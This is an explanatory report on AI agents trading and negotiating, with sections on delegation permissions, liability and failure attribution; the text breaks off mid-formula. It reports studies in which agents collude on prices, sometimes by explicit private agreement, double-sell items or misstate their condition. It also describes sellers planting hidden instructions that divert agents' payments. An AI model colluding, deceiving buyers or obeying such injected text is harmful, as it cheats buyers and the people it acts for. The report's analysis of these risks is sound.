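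The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models. When the agents wrote their own search queries, the commercial models did better than a simple rule that ignored amenities and bought from the cheapest business with the right items, but no better than a random choice among the businesses that met the whole request. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But finding those three among 300 businesses is a large part of what a customer would want an agent to do.

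Longer lists of search results made the outcome worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

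### The first offer usually wins

One likely reason is that agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive. In a separate test, they chose the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third.

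An agent that asks 20 hauliers for quotes and accepts the first one to arrive will pay £1,000 on average, the same as if it had asked only one. The hauliers would also gain more from faster agents than from lower prices. Bansal and colleagues describe accepting the first offer as speed beating quality, but they don't mention any quality difference between the proposals in their test, and a customer loses nothing by taking the first of three equal offers. The test is therefore good evidence that agents rarely wait, but weaker evidence of how much customers lose as a result.

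The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a hotel-booking test by Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three hotels and showed each choice in two orders. Five small models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. The others were much less affected by the order. But the models saw all the options at once, so the test doesn't show whether they would wait for a later offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias towards the first option in AI shopping agents.

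Even models that compare the options can make very different purchases. Given the same choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The more expensive rooms were often better, but a firm may not want to pay for that. The smallest model in the GPT-5.4 family would pay an extra $500 a night for one more point in a hotel's review score, compared with $107 for the largest. A firm that switches to a smaller model to save on computing could therefore pay more for hotels, even if its travel policy stays the same.

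Sellers can also try to influence the choice. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add invented awards, false reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The model a buyer uses therefore also affects how much the buyer loses to dishonest sellers.

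### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than 10 minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

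Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and carried out the trades from only one of them. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same people offered the same things in every version, so Anthropic could see what changed with the model.

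People with Opus agents each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the average price was only about $20. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates include only completed deals, so part of the advantage may come from Opus agents finding better opportunities rather than bargaining harder.

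The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 was fair, and gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus agents and 4.06 to deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could be chance, but with so few people it is also compatible with nearly 80% of users preferring Opus. The fairness ratings are therefore better evidence than these preferences that people overlooked the difference.

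Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale. The agents also made mistakes that a person would probably have caught. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another invented a story about moving house.

A firm could easily overlook losses of this size. If it makes 5,000 small purchases a year and overpays by $2.45 each time, it loses about $12,000, although no single invoice looks wrong. To check for such losses, it could randomly assign similar purchases to two agents and compare the average prices. If prices typically vary by about $10, it would need around 260 purchases per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a $2.45 difference.

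### Who gains from a negotiation

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a more complicated pattern than the one Project Deal might suggest, that a firm should simply use the most capable agent it can get. They studied 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was, and the seller did not. The two agents had up to ten rounds to agree on quantity and payment, and both had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money.

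The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. But the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

Stronger models created more joint profit but didn't always get a larger share of it. When the buyer and seller ran on the same model, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. As a seller against the other companies' strongest models, Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the profit. So an agent that buys well may sell poorly. Anthropic compared only its own models, so its experiment could not have revealed such differences between suppliers.

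The rules of the negotiation also mattered. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The split depended even more on what the prompts told both agents about how much each side would lose from delay. This information explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's conditions produced. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a firm can't simply copy another firm's prompt.

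Agents may also fail to use a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored whether they had a good alternative to the deal or were short of time. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and agents tended to concede more when their position was strong than when it was weak. A firm using such an agent might get no benefit from having three other suppliers ready to deliver.

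### Deals that sellers can't honour

A buyer gains little from a good price if the seller doesn't have the goods. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each and let the agents trade for 30 days. They then had five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, take turns running 20 of the agents for another week.

Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Sales targets and deadlines made every model do this more often. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers committed to went through on the platform even though the item was missing or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When users told their agents to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from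 selling items the agents never had.

The marketplace's design contributed to the double promises because accepting an offer did not reserve the item. Wang and colleagues chose this design to resemble sites where people arrange sales by message. A marketplace could prevent many of these cases by reserving the item for the first buyer, just as a shared ledger can reserve money before an agent spends it. A reservation would not stop a seller from listing something it doesn't own or exaggerating an item's condition.

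### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Comparing offers also helps less if all the sellers charge too much. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Suppose two hauliers each earn £500 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £800 that day, but a price war then leaves both with £200 a day. Undercutting doesn't pay if

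D − C ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × (C − N)

D is the profit on the day of the price cut (£800), C the profit at the high price (£500) and N the profit in the price war (£200). δ is how much the seller values tomorrow's profit relative to today's. With these figures, the condition holds if δ is at least 0.5, so the seller keeps its price high unless it cares mainly about today's profit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover this behaviour.

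In its August 2026 research on groups of agents, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product. Each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but doesn't say how high those prices were. Matching prices alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with identical costs would also end up charging the same price.

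In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. Most of the sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1. Prompts made the sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
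| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level, as the theory predicts. It doesn't explain why three sellers charged more than two did, so the exact figures could be quite different in other markets. But collusion was hard to sustain with five sellers, or when the sellers had different aims or information.

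High prices can also have other causes. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small trial in which two sellers ran on GPT-6-Luna. The competitive price was $1.47, and $1.93 would have maximised their joint profit. In three of five markets, both sellers' prices settled in a range around $1.93. When the researchers replaced one seller with a new agent, the pair mostly left that range, but customers didn't benefit because the new agents started with even higher prices. The new agents seem to have misjudged the market rather than colluded.

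To prove collusion, researchers have to show how sellers would respond to a price cut. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and colleagues that comes closer to this. They altered agents' written reasoning and observed what the agents did next. The results suggest that agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation. Small changes in the prompt also made a large difference to prices.

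In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), optimising the sellers' prompts for profit made their collusion more stable, and it continued in similar markets the agents had not seen. Improving a sales agent's prompt until profits rise is ordinary business practice, so a supplier might cause collusion without intending to.

The software around the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Ordinary learning algorithms ended up charging close to cost in 25 of 28 pairings. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. When two agents instead received a summary of past results and only periodically updated the odds of charging each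 price, their prices fell towards the competitive level. The two designs differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

### What a buyer or marketplace can change

A firm can stop its agent from accepting the first offer by having software hold all the quotes until a deadline and then show them together in random order. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but making agents read their messages first helped with the shared food orders and bookings. The firm could lose a good offer that expires before the deadline, so the deadline should depend on how quickly the market moves.

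The loss-making contracts are simpler to prevent. Before the agent commits the firm, software can calculate the profit at the agreed price and quantity and reject any deal that would lose money. Liang and Xu recommend this check for weaker models in particular. It would not catch a profitable deal that is worse than another supplier's offer, so the firm also needs a maximum price based on competing quotes.

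A marketplace can replace free bargaining with fixed rules, such as deferred acceptance, which could match workers to jobs. Each worker applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice until there are no applications left to make. If everyone states their true preferences, the result is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches.

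Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared several matching rules with free negotiation among agents. The rules generally produced more stable and efficient matches, and agents stated their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But the tests covered only one-to-one matches, such as jobs and school places, which are a simpler problem than a firm faces when it buys from several hauliers at different prices.

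Auctions are better suited to setting prices. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. The bidder that values the item most can therefore bid too low and lose, which reduces the total value the auction produces. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) reports simulations in which this loss was often much smaller than the theoretical worst case, especially when the competing models were similarly capable. This supports using a simple auction, but total value includes the sellers' profits, so the result doesn't show that buyers would pay less.

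A buyer can guard against collusion by asking for sealed quotes, so that it sees every price and each supplier sees only its own. The evidence for this is indirect. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were lower when one seller had less data, but they didn't test hiding prices from both sellers. Hiding prices from buyers as well could make matters worse, since *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) cites theoretical work in which agents' searches harm the market when information doesn't flow well enough.

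A buyer can also invite more suppliers, preferably ones that set their prices in different ways. Keppo and colleagues found prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level when a language-model agent competed with an older kind of learning algorithm. But mixing pricing methods doesn't always keep prices low. Bichler and colleagues found that when a language-model agent faced a simple program that slightly undercut its rival, the agent could set a high price and the program would raise its own to just below it. A buyer that receives several nearly identical quotes should therefore also compare them with the suppliers' likely costs, because even the lowest quote may be high.

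## When agents delegate to agents, who authorised the action and who answers for it?

An agent that pays a bill or opens a file uses authority that a person gave it. When it delegates some of that authority to another agent, it can become unclear what the person authorised, even if the task is only to answer one question inside one company.

Suppose Maya manages a client project, and her colleague Tom is away. She asks the company's assistant agent when he will be back. The assistant can't open personnel files, so it asks the personnel-records agent, which can read everything in them. The records agent replies that Tom is having cancer treatment and will be away until 1 June, and the assistant passes both details on to Maya.

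Maya has permission to see when colleagues are away, but not why. She also has permission to use the assistant, which has permission to query the records agent, which has permission to read Tom's file. Every step was within somebody's permissions, yet Maya received information the company had decided to keep from her.

### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler on a computer shared by paying customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

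The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts for someone else but has wider authority than they do. It was "confused" because it had authority from both the operator and the customer, and couldn't distinguish which it was using when it opened the file. The records agent similarly used the company's authority to answer Maya's question. The same thing happened in most of Ma and colleagues' simulated data requests.

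Language models make the problem worse because any text they read can act as a request. If the assistant opens an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to fetch the staff list, the request comes from an outsider with no permissions.

### Passing on the requester's permissions

The remedy is to send Maya's permissions along with her question and have ordinary software check them before the records agent sees the file. The authority available at the end of the chain is then

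R ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ T

R is what the requester may do, A₁ to Aₙ are what each agent in the chain may do, and T is what the task needs. The symbol ∩ means only what all of these have in common.

| Source of the limit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Maya | Job titles, calendars, leave dates |
| Assistant | Job titles, calendars, leave dates, room bookings |
| Records agent | Everything in the personnel file |
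| This task | Leave dates |
| All four combined | Leave dates |

The database now returns only "away until 1 June". The records agent can't reveal the diagnosis because it never receives it. This is safer than giving the agent the whole file and telling it to be discreet.

This rule is sometimes too strict. For example, Maya may need the total labour cost of her project, which is calculated from salaries she is not allowed to see. The company can approve a program that reads the salaries and returns only the total, but it must set a minimum team size, because on a team of two Maya could subtract her own pay and learn her colleague's.

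Carrying over Maya's permissions also doesn't protect the information she is allowed to see. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant send her files to an outsider, so limiting what the assistant can do for a task matters as much as limiting what the person can access.

### Identity and expiring authority

This only works if each agent has its own identity. If all the agents log in through one shared account, the database can't identify which agent is making a request or for whom. With separate identities, the company can issue the assistant an access token, a signed piece of data that a service checks before it responds. The token might name Maya as the requester and the assistant as the agent acting for her, permit access only to leave dates, and work only with the personnel database.

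The token should also expire quickly. If Maya moves to another department at noon, a token issued that morning for the whole day would keep her old access until the evening. A ten-minute token would stop working by 12:10.

An agent that passes a token on should be able to remove permissions but not add any. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed a token with this property in *Macaroons* (2014). It carries a list of restrictions and a code, which a program calculates in steps:

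s₀ = H(K, id)

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

K is a key that only the issuing service holds, id identifies the token, and cᵢ is the i-th restriction. H is a keyed hash, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the assistant holds a token with code s₁ and adds the restriction "leave dates only", which produces s₂. It sends the records agent the list of restrictions and s₂, but not s₁. The records agent could add another restriction, but it can't remove the assistant's, because it would have to work out s₁ from s₂. The service repeats the calculation from K and rejects the token if the result doesn't match the token's code.

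But the assistant still has s₁ and its wider authority. Properly restricting a token also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well. An agent permitted to read Tom's leave dates can still give Maya the wrong date.

### Standards for delegation

Companies can use existing standards for some of this. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains it, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension that lets a program swap one token for another that suits the next step. The extension distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token makes the request look as if it came from Maya herself, while with delegation it names both Maya and the agent acting for her.

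A delegation token can also list the earlier agents in the chain. But under the standard, services should treat those names only as information, not as grounds for deciding on access. The standard also lets the server that issues the new token decide how much authority to include. A company could therefore follow the standard and still let authority widen along the chain.

Work on agents is at an earlier stage. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing standards can handle simple cases inside one organisation, but not agents that delegate to one another across several organisations. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and asked industry for comments. The IETF has received proposals to add agents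 to OAuth, but anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

Until a common standard exists, a company that connects agents from different suppliers has to settle the details with each supplier. The most important detail is whether the supplier's agent will accept a request that arrives without the requester's permissions.

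### Cause, prevention and payment

Suppose Maya then asks the assistant to tell the client why the work is late. The assistant comes from supplier A, the records agent from supplier B and the company's email agent from supplier C. The email agent tells the client that Tom is having cancer treatment. Tom finds out and wants compensation.

All three agents helped to cause the harm. The assistant left out Maya's permissions, the records agent gave the diagnosis, and the email agent sent it outside the company. If any of them had acted differently, the client would not know. (Proving this from the records is a separate problem.)

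Responsibility for preventing the harm is a separate question. The company connected the agents without making them pass on permissions, and it may never have assigned anyone to check. Whoever was responsible for preventing the harm may not be the one who has to pay for it. For example, an employer often has to pay for a driver's accident even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well.

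People often blame the agent, which obscures who authorised the action and who answers for it. In *The accountability vacuum* (2026), Medsker and Virmani argue that calling an agent "autonomous" makes a failure seem explained without identifying anyone responsible. They point out that when an agent deletes a company's live system, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They add that agents act too fast for people to intercept. If so, most of the responsibility for preventing failures lies with the people who make those decisions beforehand.

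Long chains of people cause a similar difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each official by what they contributed and whether they acted freely and with the knowledge one could expect of them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the others did, and blaming everyone equally, because that ignores the differences between them.

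Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Designers, programmers, safety engineers, hospital staff and managers had all played a part. Nissenbaum warned that people can use the computer as a scapegoat. She also separated accountability from liability, since paying a victim doesn't establish who should have acted differently.

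By Thompson's test, the three suppliers and the company aren't equally responsible for what happened to Tom. If supplier B decided that its agent would answer without asking who wanted the information, the supplier could have expected this kind of disclosure. Supplier C may have had no way to know that the sentence about Tom came from a confidential file.

### What the law already settles

An early Canadian ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), held that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its own chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

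British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, who had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Because it involved only one company and one chatbot, it also doesn't settle how several suppliers should share a loss.

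A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. A company therefore shouldn't expect protection from a note under its assistant's answers telling people to verify them.

Courts may find it harder to treat an agent like an employee. Under respondeat superior, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this doctrine applies only if the employee committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. An agent has no legal duties to breach, so courts have to either pretend that it does or find a person at fault. LawAI suggests that giving agents real legal duties would be clearer.

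That wouldn't require making agents pay. An agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless to Tom. In a paper described by Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), two legal scholars reject both legal personality for AI and the view that it is a mere tool. They argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or organisations.

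**Contracts.** Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of the legal status of the deals in Project Deal, which agents made without anyone approving each sale. In most of the United States, the lack of approval would not in itself invalidate a deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by 49 states, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

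The law is less certain on whether a principal can escape a bad deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a currency exchange reversed trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court considered what the programmer had known, and found that he hadn't known the other side would trade by mistake. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language-model agent, which may offer terms that no programmer foresaw.

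The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the UN's trade law commission, offers countries a rule for actions that the user of an automated system could not reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The man in Project Deal whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned would probably still have to pay under this rule, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

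The EU AI Act gives separate duties to a system's provider, which develops it or puts its own name on it, and its deployer, which uses it at work. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and explain how to use it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

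An agent that looks up leave dates is probably not high-risk, but one that evaluates employees' performance is. The deployer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the company starts using the records agent to choose whom to promote, the company could take on supplier B's duties as well as its own.

These duties mainly concern prevention, not compensation, and most are not yet in force. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027–2028 and withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one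 system.

Some victims have other ways to seek compensation. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of negligence. They cover injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not disclosures like Tom's. For those, people can already claim compensation, including for distress, under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

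### Who should pay when three suppliers' agents fail?

Suppose Tom loses £20,000. The case for making his employer pay is that it chose the agents, connected them and benefits from their work. It was also the only party that could see the whole chain, since supplier B may not have known that its agent's answers would reach an email agent. Tom also knows who his employer is, but may never have heard of the suppliers.

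This gives the employer a good reason to control what the records agent can read. But suppose supplier B changed its model, and an agent that used to withhold diagnoses began to reveal them. The employer would pay for a change it didn't know about, and B's contract might prevent it from recovering the money. If suppliers rarely pay, they have less reason to test their updates.

The case for making developers pay is that they know most about their models and can fix a flaw once for every customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that holding creators liable was the best guarantee of safety. But existing US law may not hold them liable. Stanciuc reports that the main hacking law requires proof of intent, and that it is unclear whether the model's builder or the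 business that used it would be to blame. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees the main gaps on the model developers' side.

Several proposals would change this, though none was law in early December 2026:

- A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that both developers and operators could face civil and criminal liability.
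- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers could be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an ambitious regime, but most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. States could still adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

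Developer liability fits Tom's case poorly. The company that trained the model behind the records agent didn't connect the three agents and never saw Maya's permissions. Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, lawyers could argue over whether answering the question was an unintended action, and whether an employee of the firm using the agent counts as a third party. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, has drafted a state bill that would make developers pay without proof of negligence or a defect, but only for catastrophic harm.

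The argument for developer liability is stronger when an agent does something its user could hardly have prevented, such as breaking into another company's computers while working on an ordinary task. The developer can examine the model, which neither the user nor the victim can do.

A third possibility is to make several parties liable. Another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer and lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. The victim can then collect the full amount from any liable party, which can recover the others' shares from them. Each party's share depends on how much it contributed to the harm.

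Suppose a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to the employer and 20% to each supplier, but supplier B has gone bankrupt. Tom would get £16,000 if each party owed only its own share, but with joint and several liability he gets the full £20,000. If the others cover B's share in proportion to their own, the employer pays £10,000, and suppliers A and C pay £5,000 each.

Tom is better off, but supplier C now pays more than its share for a failure it may have done little to cause. Claimants could come to prefer suing a wealthy supplier, even one with a small share of the responsibility. Dividing the responsibility also takes evidence about what each agent contributed, which the parties may not have.

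European data protection law already works in a similar way. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, an employer and a supplier that handles data on its behalf can each owe the victim the full amount if both are responsible for the damage. But the supplier is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. Supplier B could avoid liability if it had only built the agent its customer asked for.

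Contracts and borders can also keep a victim or a deployer from recovering money. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the proposed US AI LEAD Act would invalidate terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to its customers. If a developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might be held liable in its place and then have to try to recover the money. Foreign developers would also have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This would help if supplier C were abroad, but the right to recover money from the bankrupt supplier B would be worth little.

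Some policymakers prefer to limit liability. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Companies might then be more open about their failures, but Tom would need another source of compensation.

In a case like Tom's, it is probably best for the employer to pay him first and then recover part of the money from any supplier whose agent fell short. The employer had the most control over the chain, and Tom wouldn't have to work out which agent did what. But this is fair to employers only if supplier contracts leave them a real right to recover the money.

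### One person for each agent and one for the whole process

An organisation can settle in advance who is responsible for prevention, whatever the law decides about payment. Singapore's government published a framework for agents in January 2026 that gives this unusual prominence. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts as limiting risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and enabling users to act responsibly. The framework recommends that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

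In May 2026, Singapore's IMDA updated its framework for agentic AI with advice and case studies on multi-agent systems and agents from other suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance and creates no right to compensation. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that data protection authorities in France, Britain and Spain have also commented on agents.

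"Meaningfully accountable" can be as concrete as a name in a register. Maya's company might record the following:

| What the person answers for | Named person | What they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Head of IT support | Whether it passes on the requester's permissions | Change its settings or switch it off |
| Records agent | Personnel data manager | What it can read, and any change by the supplier | Remove its access or switch it off |
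| Email agent | Communications manager | Whom it can write to and what it can send | Block outside messages |
| Answering clients' questions, from request to email | Director of client services | What passes between the agents, and the combined result | Stop all three and require changes |

If the company named only the first three people, each could reasonably explain their part in Tom's case. The assistant sent a permitted query, the records agent answered a permitted agent, and the email agent sent the text it received. The failure was in what the agents passed to each other, which none of the three people was responsible for checking. Before launch, the director should have asked whether Maya's permissions would reach the personnel database, and tested the whole chain with a question like hers.

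Naming only the director would leave a different gap, because a director of client services is unlikely to notice that supplier B has changed its model or that someone has given the records agent access to medical notes. An agent may also serve several processes. If the personnel data manager widens its access for payroll, the directors of every process that uses the agent need to know beforehand, because the change can alter their results too.

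Each entry should name a person and a substitute, because listing a department or committee would bring back the problem of many hands. For an agent from outside, the register should also list a contact at the supplier. But the person answering for the agent should work for the company, because the supplier's staff can't decide what the company's agents are allowed to read.

The named people also need enough time, information and authority to do the job. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If the director can't stop the email agent without the IT department's approval, the company has to give the director that power or name somebody in the register who already has it.

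## Can an auditor find out which agent caused a failure?

Tom's employer can recover money from a supplier only if it can prove what that supplier's agent did. The main evidence is the trace of the agents' messages and actions. Working out from this evidence which agents caused the outcome, called attribution, can be difficult even when the trace is complete.

Finding the agent at fault is difficult partly because the relevant facts are spread over several agents. Maya's permissions were in the company's directory, the records agent had the whole personnel file, and the email agent had only a sentence about a colleague's illness. To judge an agent's action, an auditor has to reconstruct what that agent could see at the time.

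Early errors also tend to surface late. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a team that had to count the films that appeared on two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, a second agent left out the film in tenth place and used the one below it instead. Because of this mistake, the team's answer at step 19 was five films, when the correct number was six. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can look more suspicious than the original mistake because they inherit it.

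### The counterfactual test

Most research on attribution looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 parts a year at £50 each and wants to know the most it could pay next year. The contract caps the price rise at 3%, so the answer is £51,500. Three agents work on the question:

1. The reading agent reports that the cap is 8%.
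2. The calculating agent multiplies 1,000 by £54 and gets £54,000.
3. The reporting agent enters £54,000 in the budget.

If the auditor fixes the cap and reruns the other two steps, the budget comes out right. The other agents correctly handled the figures they received, so the decisive error is at step 1.

Now suppose the calculating agent also takes the quantity from an old order and uses 1,200 parts instead of 1,000.

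| What the auditor corrects | Budget |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £64,800 |
| Only the cap | £61,800 |
| Only the quantity | £54,000 |
| Both | £51,500 |

Either mistake alone makes the budget wrong, so correcting just one doesn't turn the failure into a success. The test therefore identifies neither agent as the cause, although both made a mistake.

A measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern deals with this by giving each step a degree of responsibility:

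responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

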